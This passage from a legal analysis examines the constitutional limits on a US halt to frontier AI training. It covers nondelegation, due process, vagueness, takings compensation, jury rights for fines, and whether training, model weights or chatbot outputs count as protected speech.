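The clause keeps this advantage only if its conditions are specific. If the Secretary had to certify only that a model is "safe", the Secretary would again be deciding how much risk to accept. The statute should also require the Secretary to issue the certificate once a developer passes the tests. Otherwise, the Secretary could keep the ban in place for any reason. Conditions that no developer can currently meet would make the ban last longer, but they would not create a delegation problem, because Congress could have banned the training outright.

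Congress would need to take similar care in giving an agency the power to move the threshold. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) notes that Congress can expressly let an agency define the terms that set its own authority. Under the federal pesticide law, for example, a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the agency declares to be one. The paper also says that specific policy guidance makes a statute less vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge. If the AI statute told the Secretary to lower the threshold as better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given ability, a court could see the adjustment as a detail. An unrestricted power to redefine "frontier AI" would let the Secretary decide who is subject to the ban, which is close to the power that Gorsuch objected to in *Gundy*.

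These limits conflict with what some supporters of AI regulation want. Mark and Scher want to require developers to show that a model is safe before training it, and they want agencies to be able to write flexible rules as the technology changes. The current test easily allows that flexibility. The stricter test would require Congress to set the main safety conditions in advance and revise them when they became outdated.

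### Does the President get more room in foreign affairs?

A broad clause would be more likely to survive a challenge if the halt concerned foreign affairs. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays an "even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy, because the President has his own constitutional powers in those areas. Gorsuch accepts a version of this idea, and has written that early Congresses could give the President broad authority over embargoes because that subject overlapped with executive power.

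Thomas argued in his *Learning Resources* dissent that the nondelegation doctrine does not apply to foreign trade, because the founding generation regarded foreign commerce as a privilege and not a right. Gorsuch disagreed, as *Reason* (2026) reports, because nothing in Article I separates true legislative powers from others that Congress may give away. *Reason* supports Gorsuch by noting that the Constitution lists the regulation of foreign commerce among Congress's legislative powers.

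Thomas's exception would not cover training inside the United States, which is not foreign trade. Kavanaugh's broader wording might, because a court could accept that a dangerous model threatens national security wherever it is trained. But the main reason for giving Congress more room to delegate in these areas is that the President already has constitutional power of his own there, and he has no evident power of that kind to forbid private research at home. If merely citing national security were enough, Congress could avoid the nondelegation doctrine for almost any important technology.

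The argument is stronger when the halt depends on what another country does. Suppose Congress banned training above 10²⁷ operations once the President certified that China had stopped comparable training, with the ban ending if the President found that China had resumed. The President would be judging the conduct of a foreign government, much as in the *Brig Aurora* embargo, and Congress would already have decided what should follow. That statute would probably pass even Gorsuch's test, although all the training it banned would take place in the United States.

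## What notice, hearing and compensation does the Constitution require?

A halt that Congress has properly authorized must still satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process and compensation for property the government takes. These protections help a developer much more against an order aimed at it alone than against a general law. A developer that wins will often get only a hearing or money, and the government could continue or reimpose the halt.

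A developer could argue more broadly that stopping AI training is so unreasonable that no procedure could make it fair. Mark and Scher expect this argument to fail, because courts uphold economic regulation that is rationally connected to a legitimate goal. Preventing a dangerous model from causing deaths would easily qualify, so the main disputes would be about procedure.

### What a developer could lose

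The government owes someone a fair procedure only when it deprives them of liberty or property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him no hearing. A property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", and he had only hoped to be rehired.

Mark and Scher infer that courts are unlikely to find a property interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, although money already spent on the project might create one. But a developer in the middle of a run can base its claim on property it already has. It owns its chips or has a contract to use them, and its code and half-trained weights may be trade secrets. An order to stop training keeps it from using that property.

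A developer that has only planned a run has a weaker claim, and its strength depends largely on the statute. If the agency must certify anyone who passes certain tests, a developer that passes is entitled to certification, and the agency can't refuse it without a fair procedure. The developer has no such entitlement if the statute provides only that the agency "may" license a large run. Mark and Scher suggest licenses that lapse unless renewed, so that no developer gains an indefinite right to train.

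The liberty argument is less promising. Under *Roth*, liberty includes the freedom to follow an ordinary occupation, but a company that can still sell its existing models and train smaller ones has not lost its occupation.

Customers would probably have no right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped funding care at a nursing home, and the residents demanded a hearing because they would have to move. The Court held that due process does not cover the indirect effects of government action against someone else.

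### One company or the whole industry

Congress does not have to hear from each developer before it passes a general ban. The leading case is *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), in which Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% and a landowner complained that nobody had heard its objections. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule covers "more than a few people", they can't all have a direct say in it. He accepted that general laws sometimes ruin people, but said that people are protected by their power over those who make the rules.

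The Court had reached the opposite result seven years earlier in *Londoner v. Denver*. Denver charged landowners for paving a street and set each owner's share by how much the paving benefited that owner's land. The Court required a hearing because the charge depended on facts about each property.

A statute that bans training above 10²⁷ operations is like the Denver valuation. A developer could object that the ban doesn't cover "more than a few" companies, since only a handful can afford such runs, but this would probably fail because the ban doesn't depend on facts about any of them and would apply to anyone who later built a large enough cluster. Letters to the same companies would be different if each relied on findings about the recipient's model or security, because each company would then have facts of its own to dispute.

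If only one company received an order, it could also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner before connecting her water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Court let her sue on the theory that the village had no rational basis for the difference. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled the company out. Mark and Scher think such claims would rarely succeed against an AI regulator, but they advise regulators to document why they treated one developer differently.

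### How much process before an overnight stop?

When an order does call for some procedure, courts decide how much by using a test that Justice Powell set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and told him his payments would stop. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court considered three factors:

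- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the added safeguard

Eldridge lost, although he might have had to wait more than a year for a decision without payments. He would get full back pay if he won, and the benefits did not depend on financial need. The agency's decision also rested mainly on doctors' reports, which an official can judge on paper. It mattered to the U.S. Supreme Court that the agency had told him its reasons and let him respond in writing before the cutoff.

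Suppose a new statute lets a Secretary suspend dangerous training, and the Secretary orders one company at 9 p.m. to stop a two-month-old run by midnight. The company has a large financial interest in continuing. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so the stop wouldn't destroy two months of work. But the chips might sit idle while the company kept paying for them. Eldridge could have recovered his missed payments, but the company couldn't recover its losses under the APA, which lets a court set aside an unlawful order but not award damages for it. A mistaken six-month stop would also do much more harm than a mistaken three-day one.

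The risk of error is also higher than in *Mathews*. The Secretary is forecasting what an unfinished model will be able to do, and the company has much of the best evidence, including its own tests of the model. A chance to respond could therefore prevent mistakes. An exchange of evidence before the June 2026 order, for example, would have let officials test Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws. Written submissions would probably be enough, since engineers can explain test results on paper.

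The government's interest in acting immediately depends on when the danger would arise. If the model would be dangerous only after release, and release is four months away, waiting three days for a reply adds almost no risk to the public. If the half-trained model can already break into computer systems, or a thief is copying its weights, even three days might be too long.

In the ordinary case, a court would probably require the government to give its reasons and allow the company a few days to respond, but not to hold a full hearing with witnesses. The company would have a stronger claim to a hearing if it held a license for the training run. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers who had been in accidents and did not post security, without considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing on possible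 fault before suspending a license. Mark and Scher cite the case as a warning to AI regulators who want to revoke a license before hearing from the developer.

### When the hearing can come after the order

In an emergency, officials can act before hearing from the people affected. The U.S. Supreme Court has let them seize diseased food this way, for example. The most useful precedent for a training halt is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981), in which the Court upheld a power to close coal mines immediately.

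Congress created that power in 1977, five years after a coal-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. If an inspection shows that a surface mine is breaking the rules in a way that creates an immediate danger to the public or significant and imminent environmental harm, the Secretary of the Interior must order the mine to stop at once. For less serious violations, the operator first gets a notice and time to fix the problem.

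A trial judge had blocked the immediate orders. Inspectors had issued three of them against one company, which lost a lot of money, and the agency's own reviewers later overturned all three. The judge thought the criteria for issuing the orders were too subjective and that the Secretary should have to answer requests for relief within 24 hours.

The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It gave several reasons why the procedure was fair:

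- Protecting the public required speed.
- The statute and regulations defined the danger in some detail. For example, they covered a reasonable expectation of serious injury before anyone could fix the problem.
- A mine operator could ask for temporary relief immediately, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. The operator could take a refusal to court.
- An order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.
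- A formal hearing and further court review were available later.

The three overturned orders did not change the result. The Court saw them as evidence that the review procedure worked, but added that a pattern of abuse might present a different case.

Congress could copy this structure for AI, and a court would probably accept it for a well-defined danger. The comparison is weaker when officials are only predicting danger. A mine inspector can see a cracked dam, and the mine must already be breaking a rule. An official who stops a lawful training run because of what the model might do next year would have trouble calling that an emergency. The case for stopping the run before a hearing would be much stronger if tests on the partly trained model had already found the dangerous ability.

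An executive halt would have more trouble meeting the conditions in *Hodel*, because no existing statute has a procedure designed for stopping a training run. Anthropic waited 18 days for Commerce to lift the June 2026 controls. That delay wasn't necessarily unconstitutional, but the company had no guaranteed date for an answer.

### Can the government keep its evidence secret?

National security doesn't remove the right to know the government's case. In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, a Chinese-owned company, bought four American companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace used by the Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed the deal. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met with officials and submitted evidence, but nobody had told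 it what facts the decision relied on.

The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had denied Ralls due process (Henderson, 2014). The company should have received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. According to Ropes & Gray (2014), the court let the government withhold classified information but held that its security interest did not justify withholding unclassified evidence. Meetings with officials were not enough, since Ralls could not respond to concerns it didn't know about.

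According to Lawfare, the trial court thought Ralls had no protected interest because it bought the companies knowing that the President might undo the deal. The appeals court disagreed. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* quotes its reasoning that Ralls's state-law property rights "fully vested" when the purchase closed. The government might likewise argue that a developer that starts a huge training run while Congress is debating a halt has accepted the risk. After *Ralls*, that argument might weaken a claim for compensation but would probably not eliminate the right to a fair procedure.

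In an AI case, the government might withhold secret sources, such as an intelligence report about a planned theft of model weights, but would have to share facts it could safely disclose, such as unclassified test results. *Ralls* would be less useful if almost all the important evidence were classified. JD Supra's *Shedding Light on CFIUS* points out that the ruling left unclear when the government must disclose its evidence. In a real emergency, a court might let the government disclose it a few days after the order.

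The ruling could also help developers get into court if a halt statute or ECRA limited ordinary review. The CFIUS statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the court could still hear a constitutional challenge to the procedure used before that decision.

### Could a developer tell in advance what is illegal?

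Due process also forbids punishing people under a law too vague for them to follow. Courts are strictest when the penalty is prison. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that courts give economic regulation more leeway because businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. A law is also easier to defend if it punishes only people who know they are doing what it forbids.

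A developer can calculate whether a planned training run will cross a compute threshold. Suppose its cluster has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses them at 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach a threshold of 10²⁷ operations in about 145 days. A developer planning a 100-day run would know that the run was safely below that limit.

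The statute could still be unclear about what to count. A developer might spend 8 × 10²⁶ operations on the main run and another 4 × 10²⁶ generating synthetic data for it. Whether the developer broke the law would depend on whether the operations spent on synthetic data count. Congress or the agency could settle this by listing what to include. Arguing that computation is a poor measure of danger would not help a developer show that the law is unclear, because a badly targeted law can still be clear.

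A capability threshold is harder to apply in advance. Suppose Congress made it a crime to train a model "likely to be able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon". Before the run, the developer would have to predict what the model will be able to do, decide how much help counts and guess what probability "likely" requires. It could extrapolate from smaller models, but experts might reasonably disagree about the result.

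The developer would cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), about a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier violent felonies. One clause covered any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Courts applied it by imagining an ordinary version of the crime and estimating its risk, without looking at what the defendant had done. The Supreme Court struck the clause down because it was too unclear how to estimate the risk and how much risk was required. But the Court didn't doubt that laws applying a standard like "substantial risk" to someone's real conduct are constitutional.

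A planned training run falls somewhere between those two situations, because the run is real but the model's abilities are still hypothetical. A court might uphold a civil rule with this wording, especially if developers could ask for a ruling before they started. A prison sentence for a developer that guessed wrong would be much harder to defend. It would be easier to defend if prosecutors had to prove the developer knew the model would probably have the banned ability, but that requirement would also make convictions rare.

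Congress could avoid most of the notice problem by making it a crime to disobey an order to stop, rather than to misjudge whether a run is too dangerous. An official would make that judgment, and the order would have to identify the run and what the developer must shut down. This works for a delegated halt and for an "is informed" letter, but a statutory halt has no official to give the warning, so a numerical threshold is more important there.

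Agencies must also give fair warning. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the agency had tightened its policy on brief indecency after the programs aired. If an AI agency lowered its threshold in June, it could not fairly punish a developer for a training run completed in May.

### Would the government have to pay for idle chips?

A claim for compensation would not usually block an order halting training. *Hodel* noted that a taking is unconstitutional only if just compensation is unavailable, so a developer would normally sue for money while the order stayed in force. The government clearly has to pay if it takes over a data center for its own use. An order that only restricts what the owner may do with its chips is much less likely to require payment.

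For most restrictions, courts use the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court considered the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could keep using the terminal as a railway station.

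Courts also apply the *Penn Central* factors to temporary bans. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), officials had stopped most building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they wrote a plan. The owners argued that the ban was automatically a taking because they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Court refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property. The land would regain its value when the ban ended, so the owners had to rely on the *Penn Central* factors. The Court did say that moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

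Unlike land, chips wear out and newer models replace them. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster is new, will be useful for five years, and cost $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, for a total of $4 billion. The table uses these invented figures to estimate what a six-month halt would cost the owner.

| Assumption | Loss in six months | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips idle, value falls evenly over five years | $400 million | 10% |
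| Same decline, but other work earns back three-quarters of the loss | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Chips idle, value falls 30% a year | About $650 million | 16% |

The second row is more realistic than the first if the halt covers only large training runs, because the company could still use the chips for inference or smaller runs. All three figures leave out staff costs, power contracts and lost profits from the delayed model. Those losses could be larger than the loss on the chips, but courts generally compensate owners for the property taken, not for lost business.

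Hundreds of millions of dollars is a serious loss, but even 16% is a small share by the standards of these cases. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court required no compensation when Los Angeles banned brickmaking on land that the owner said would fall in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

The developer's expectations would give it a better argument, because it can say that it bought the chips when no federal law limited training. The government would answer that companies building a technology they describe as dangerous should expect regulation. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. The developer's claim would be weaker for chips bought after Congress passed a halt statute.

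The character of the order would usually favor the government, since a general safety rule doesn't seize anything. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is an especially close precedent. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to essential war work, and the mines stayed closed for more than two years. The Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

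A six-month general halt would probably not require compensation. A developer would have a stronger claim if the halt lasted for years, applied only to that developer and left its chips with no other use. An order to delete its half-trained weights would also strengthen its claim. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and the developer couldn't recover the deleted weights when the halt ended. The government might reply that it doesn't owe compensation for destroying something dangerous, but it would need to show that keeping the weights locked up was not enough.

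### Fines and the right to a jury

An agency can order a developer to stop training without a jury trial, but a fine may require one. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in civil cases of the kind that English courts of law once heard. Those courts awarded money, while separate courts of equity issued orders such as injunctions without a jury.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house proceedings to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. The Court reasoned that the fine was meant to punish him and that the charge closely resembled a common-law claim. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties.

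The U.S. Supreme Court limited that threat on June 4, 2026, in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T*. The FCC had fined mobile phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Both companies paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them a jury, but the Court ruled against them 8–1.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's orders did not legally oblige anyone to pay. If a company refused, the Justice Department would have to sue and prove the whole case again to a jury. In the meantime, the company owed no interest, and the FCC could not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* (2026) notes that the Court relied partly on the explicit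 right to a jury in the FCC's statute.

Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have returned the money, because the companies believed in good faith that they had to pay. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports that he pointed to mandatory wording in the FCC's orders. An AI agency with the same powers should make clear that a company can wait for a trial before paying.

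Suppose a halt statute sets a fine of $1 million a day, and a developer keeps training for 60 days after an order to stop. Under the FCC's procedure, the agency could propose a $60 million fine, but the government would collect nothing until it won in court or the company chose to pay. A developer expecting billions from the finished model might accept that risk. The government would need a court injunction or a criminal prosecution to stop the run. A defendant facing a serious prison sentence has a separate right to a jury.

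Congress could instead let the agency impose binding fines without a jury. Under *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), an agency may do this for some new statutory duties that have no common-law equivalent, and a ban on training above 10²⁷ operations seems to create such a duty. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it, but the justices could narrow it further. Commerce would have another argument for fines under ECRA, because the Court has listed foreign commerce among the subjects that agencies may decide without a jury. That argument would be much weaker if Commerce used export law to punish a company for training a model inside the United States.

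## Is training an AI model protected speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the President and federal agencies to the same limit. To challenge a training halt under the First Amendment, a developer would first have to show that the halt restricts speech. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for the halt.

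No court appears to have decided whether training is speech. A judge would probably find that the computation is not speech in itself. The developer would then have to argue that a halt restricts speech indirectly, by stopping the company from making a model that writes and answers questions.

### Three cases about computer code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, and the State Department told him he needed a munitions license to "export" either one. Officials later dropped their claim over the paper, but the Commerce Department, which took over the licensing, still required a license to put encryption source code on the internet.

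In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that text doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a function. Bernstein could easily show that he meant his code for readers, since it filled fewer than four printed pages and lacked a component it needed to encrypt anything.

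Mark and Scher overstate the decision when they cite it as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The judges expressly gave no opinion on object code. The decision is also no longer precedent, because the court withdrew it nearly five months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal trial courts in four states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department said its export rules covered four of his five programs, although he could freely export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to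 a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. It said that what the code does matters later, when a judge decides how far the government may regulate it. The court sent the case back because Commerce had since changed its rules.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to the government. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, because a programmer can learn from reading it. But it distinguished between the information a program conveys to a reader and what the program makes a computer do. A recipe has no effect until a cook reads it, understands it and decides to follow it, whereas a program can take effect at a single click. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and upheld an order to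 take it down, reasoning that the order targeted only the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which is not speech.

*Corley* also discussed an earlier case about software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures. The sellers had told customers to obey the signals "with no second-guessing". Drawing on that case, the court said that a programmer can use code to communicate with another programmer, and sometimes with the program's user, but that instructions to a computer are never protected speech.

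A developer that starts a training run is giving instructions to computers, whereas Bernstein, Junger and Corley wanted to publish code and did not need to claim a right to run it.

### What a halt might restrict

The answer depends on what exactly the order forbids.

| What the order restricts | Example | Does the First Amendment cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code that people write | A ban on sharing training programs | Very likely |
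| The training computation | A ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations | Probably not, taken alone |
| Model weights | A ban on publishing a finished model's weights | Unsettled |
| The model's outputs | A ban on chatbot answers about elections | Probably, at least to some extent |
| Research publications | A ban on papers about faster training methods | Yes |

Training programs are mostly written in ordinary programming languages, and engineers read, discuss and teach them. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms. They add that a company's private code raises different concerns from Bernstein's academic work. A halt could let engineers keep writing and sharing training code while forbidding them to run it at large scale.

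Research papers are the clearest case of protected speech. Mark and Scher expect full protection for academic research and possibly somewhat less for commercial research. A government might still want to restrict papers that describe better algorithms, because these let a developer reach a given ability with less computation and stay under the threshold. If a halt statute also banned publishing such methods, that ban would restrict speech directly, whether or not a court considered training to be speech.

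For First Amendment purposes, experiments fall somewhere between scientific papers and ordinary business activity. A developer might argue that a large training run is an experiment and that nobody can publish results without first getting them. But courts have protected scientific publications much more clearly than experiments. The government already restricts research on human subjects and dangerous germs, and a right to experiment would put many of those rules in doubt.

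### Are a model's outputs anyone's speech?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should usually protect its answers. In their view, the answers can be partly the developer's speech, because the developer chooses how the model should respond. They give more weight to users' rights to receive information and to use a program to help them write.

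The right to receive information has good support. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee requested it in writing. The Supreme Court ruled for the addressees without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Mark and Scher note that Volokh makes a similar point about the words of dead people, which the law protects for the sake of the living.

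In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) considers it unnecessary to search for a human speaker. The Supreme Court has protected video games, in which the player's actions help determine what happens on screen. If the government stops a chatbot from answering a tenant's question about her legal rights, she loses the information no matter who the speaker is.

Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, arguing that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model generates output. Developers build these systems to produce almost any content, including ideas the developers have never considered or would reject. They don't write the weights, and they can't predict the answer to a new prompt. Salib compares them to parents, who don't speak through their children. The user isn't the speaker either, because people ask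 a model questions to get something other than their own thoughts. Nor can the company be the speaker, since its speech rights come from the people in it.

Salib still allows outputs some protection, because users have an interest in hearing them and a model can be a tool for a person's own speech, like a loudspeaker. Courts review limits on listening and on such tools less strictly than limits on speech itself. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison go further in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), arguing that a model has no intention to communicate, so its outputs are not speech and users have little or no right to receive them. They allow for an exception when a developer directs a model to produce a particular output.

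Salib is convincing about developers. It is hard to call an answer a company's own message when nobody at the company has read it or could have predicted it. The argument about users is harder to rebut, and a court that wanted to avoid deciding who is speaking could rely on it. But it helps less against a training halt than against a ban on chatbots, because existing models would keep answering and users would lose only the answers of a model that doesn't exist yet.

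### What courts have said about AI

The Supreme Court came closest to this question in 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if it uses algorithms to apply its standards. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid.

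In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett imagined a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful posts (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a language model decides what is hateful. Barrett was one of only five justices who joined the whole majority opinion (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt about decisions that even an algorithm's programmers can't explain. At least four justices therefore see a possible difference between a person's choice and a model's.

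Justice Barrett's question could better support a claim that training is speech than a claim that outputs are, because people make many choices when they train a model but usually none about a particular answer. Justice Jackson wrote separately that courts must examine how each regulated activity works, rather than ask whether a company is generally in the business of expression. That approach could hurt either side. A developer, for example, couldn't win just by showing that its chatbot produces speech.

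*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first case in which a chatbot's outputs were directly at issue. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on its app, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. A federal judge in Florida let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the outputs were speech "at this stage". According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge used the phrase "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model). Lyons reports that the case settled without a definitive answer on whether the outputs were speech.

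Free-speech groups objected strongly to the judge's order. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question whether words strung together are speech. Their concern is reasonable, but the order was more limited than their reaction suggests. The judge refused to end the case early and left the company free to raise the issue again with more evidence.

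Rulings in 2026 have not settled the question. In August, a federal judge in San Jose ruled in a case about a California law on social media feeds that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block posts but not its automated recommendations. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) sharply criticizes this distinction. The ruling suggests that some judges share Barrett's doubts about automated choices, though it concerned posts that people had written.

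Two suits over AI outputs are also under way. In July a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In the other suit, the widow of a Florida State University shooting victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense. In such cases, the more firmly a developer claims the outputs as its own speech, the harder it is to deny responsibility for them.

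### Can weights that nobody reads be speech?

If a model's weights are speech, then training is the act of creating speech, and a developer can claim protection for it without relying on the model's outputs. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes this argument for language models, but not for models of protein folding or the board game Go. He distinguishes algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from weights, which are data. He argues that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech. People also chose that collection, and the law protects editors who choose and arrange other people's words. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's.

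Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein had already argued the opposite. Paradis quotes their argument that no human writes the weights and "no human can even read them". Paradis answers that nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either, yet both carry protected speech. Speech also doesn't need a clear meaning, since the First Amendment protects music without words.

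The comparison between a model and a CD is weaker than it first appears, because a CD player plays the song the musicians recorded, while a model gives answers that may appear nowhere in its training data and may contradict one another. Paradis concedes both differences but finds nothing in existing law that makes them matter, though a court could easily decide that they do. A court might also doubt the comparison with an editor, because an anthology's readers see the poems the editor picked, while a chatbot's users usually never see the training data.

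Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't cover model weights, which they compare to object code because both instruct a machine. Engineers don't discuss a model's billions of numbers one by one as cryptographers might discuss Snuffle. Atkinson and colleagues object to treating models as code. If they are right, the code cases are less useful to either side.

Someone who publishes weights has a stronger First Amendment claim than someone who only makes them. Researchers study published weights to learn how models work, so publication might count as communication between programmers under *Corley*. That argument wouldn't help a company that keeps its weights secret and only wants to finish a training run. Paradis's theory would, because he argues that even a law limiting the size of language models restricts speech. On that view, a compute threshold would be like a legal limit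 on the resolution of photographs.

### Do developers express themselves by training?

Another argument is based on what the developer's staff do during training. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden argues that training Claude is expressive, whether or not Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. Anthropic's employees write a long document, which they call a constitution, describing the values they want the model to have, and then train the model on it. During training, they have to judge whether it refuses too many requests, how often it should revise its answers and when to stop before it becomes preachy.

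The main precedent is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because custom websites would express a message she rejected. Özden argues that the government likewise cannot make Anthropic train a model on values the company rejects. Such a demand would raise a serious First Amendment issue. If training were expressive, a federal propaganda standard for chatbots, for instance, would be very hard to defend.

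A general halt makes no such demand. The developer can still publish its constitution and train a smaller model on it. The argument also fits later stages of training better than pre-training, when the model mostly learns to predict text. Özden accepts that proposed compute thresholds are content-neutral, meaning they apply regardless of what a model is taught to say.

The result could change if Congress described the banned training by its message or values. Özden contrasts a law against training a civilian AI to kill with a law against robots that kill. A company could comply with the second by adding a mechanical safety device, without changing the model's values. By the same logic, a halt on models "trained to promote extremism" would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a halt on training runs above 10²⁷ operations.

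### Does banning the tool restrict the speech?

Even if training expresses nothing, a developer can argue that the government may not suppress speech by banning what people need to produce it. Some courts protect the process of creating speech as well as the result. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the Ninth Circuit struck down a ban on tattoo parlors because it saw no difference between protecting a tattoo and protecting the act of tattooing. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit sided with people who wanted to record the police in public, reasoning that a right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid anyone to make it.

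Cases like those on tattooing are less helpful if a model's outputs are nobody's speech. A tattoo artist and customer choose what the tattoo will show, but a partly trained model has no particular message, and its users will later decide what to ask it.

*Minneapolis Star and Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) offers an argument for protecting training even if training itself has no message, because ink has no message either. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink used in publications but exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publisher used in a year. In 1974 only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed any tax, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court did not find that the legislature meant to punish anyone, but it struck the tax down because the state had singled out the press for special treatment and placed the burden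 on a few large papers.

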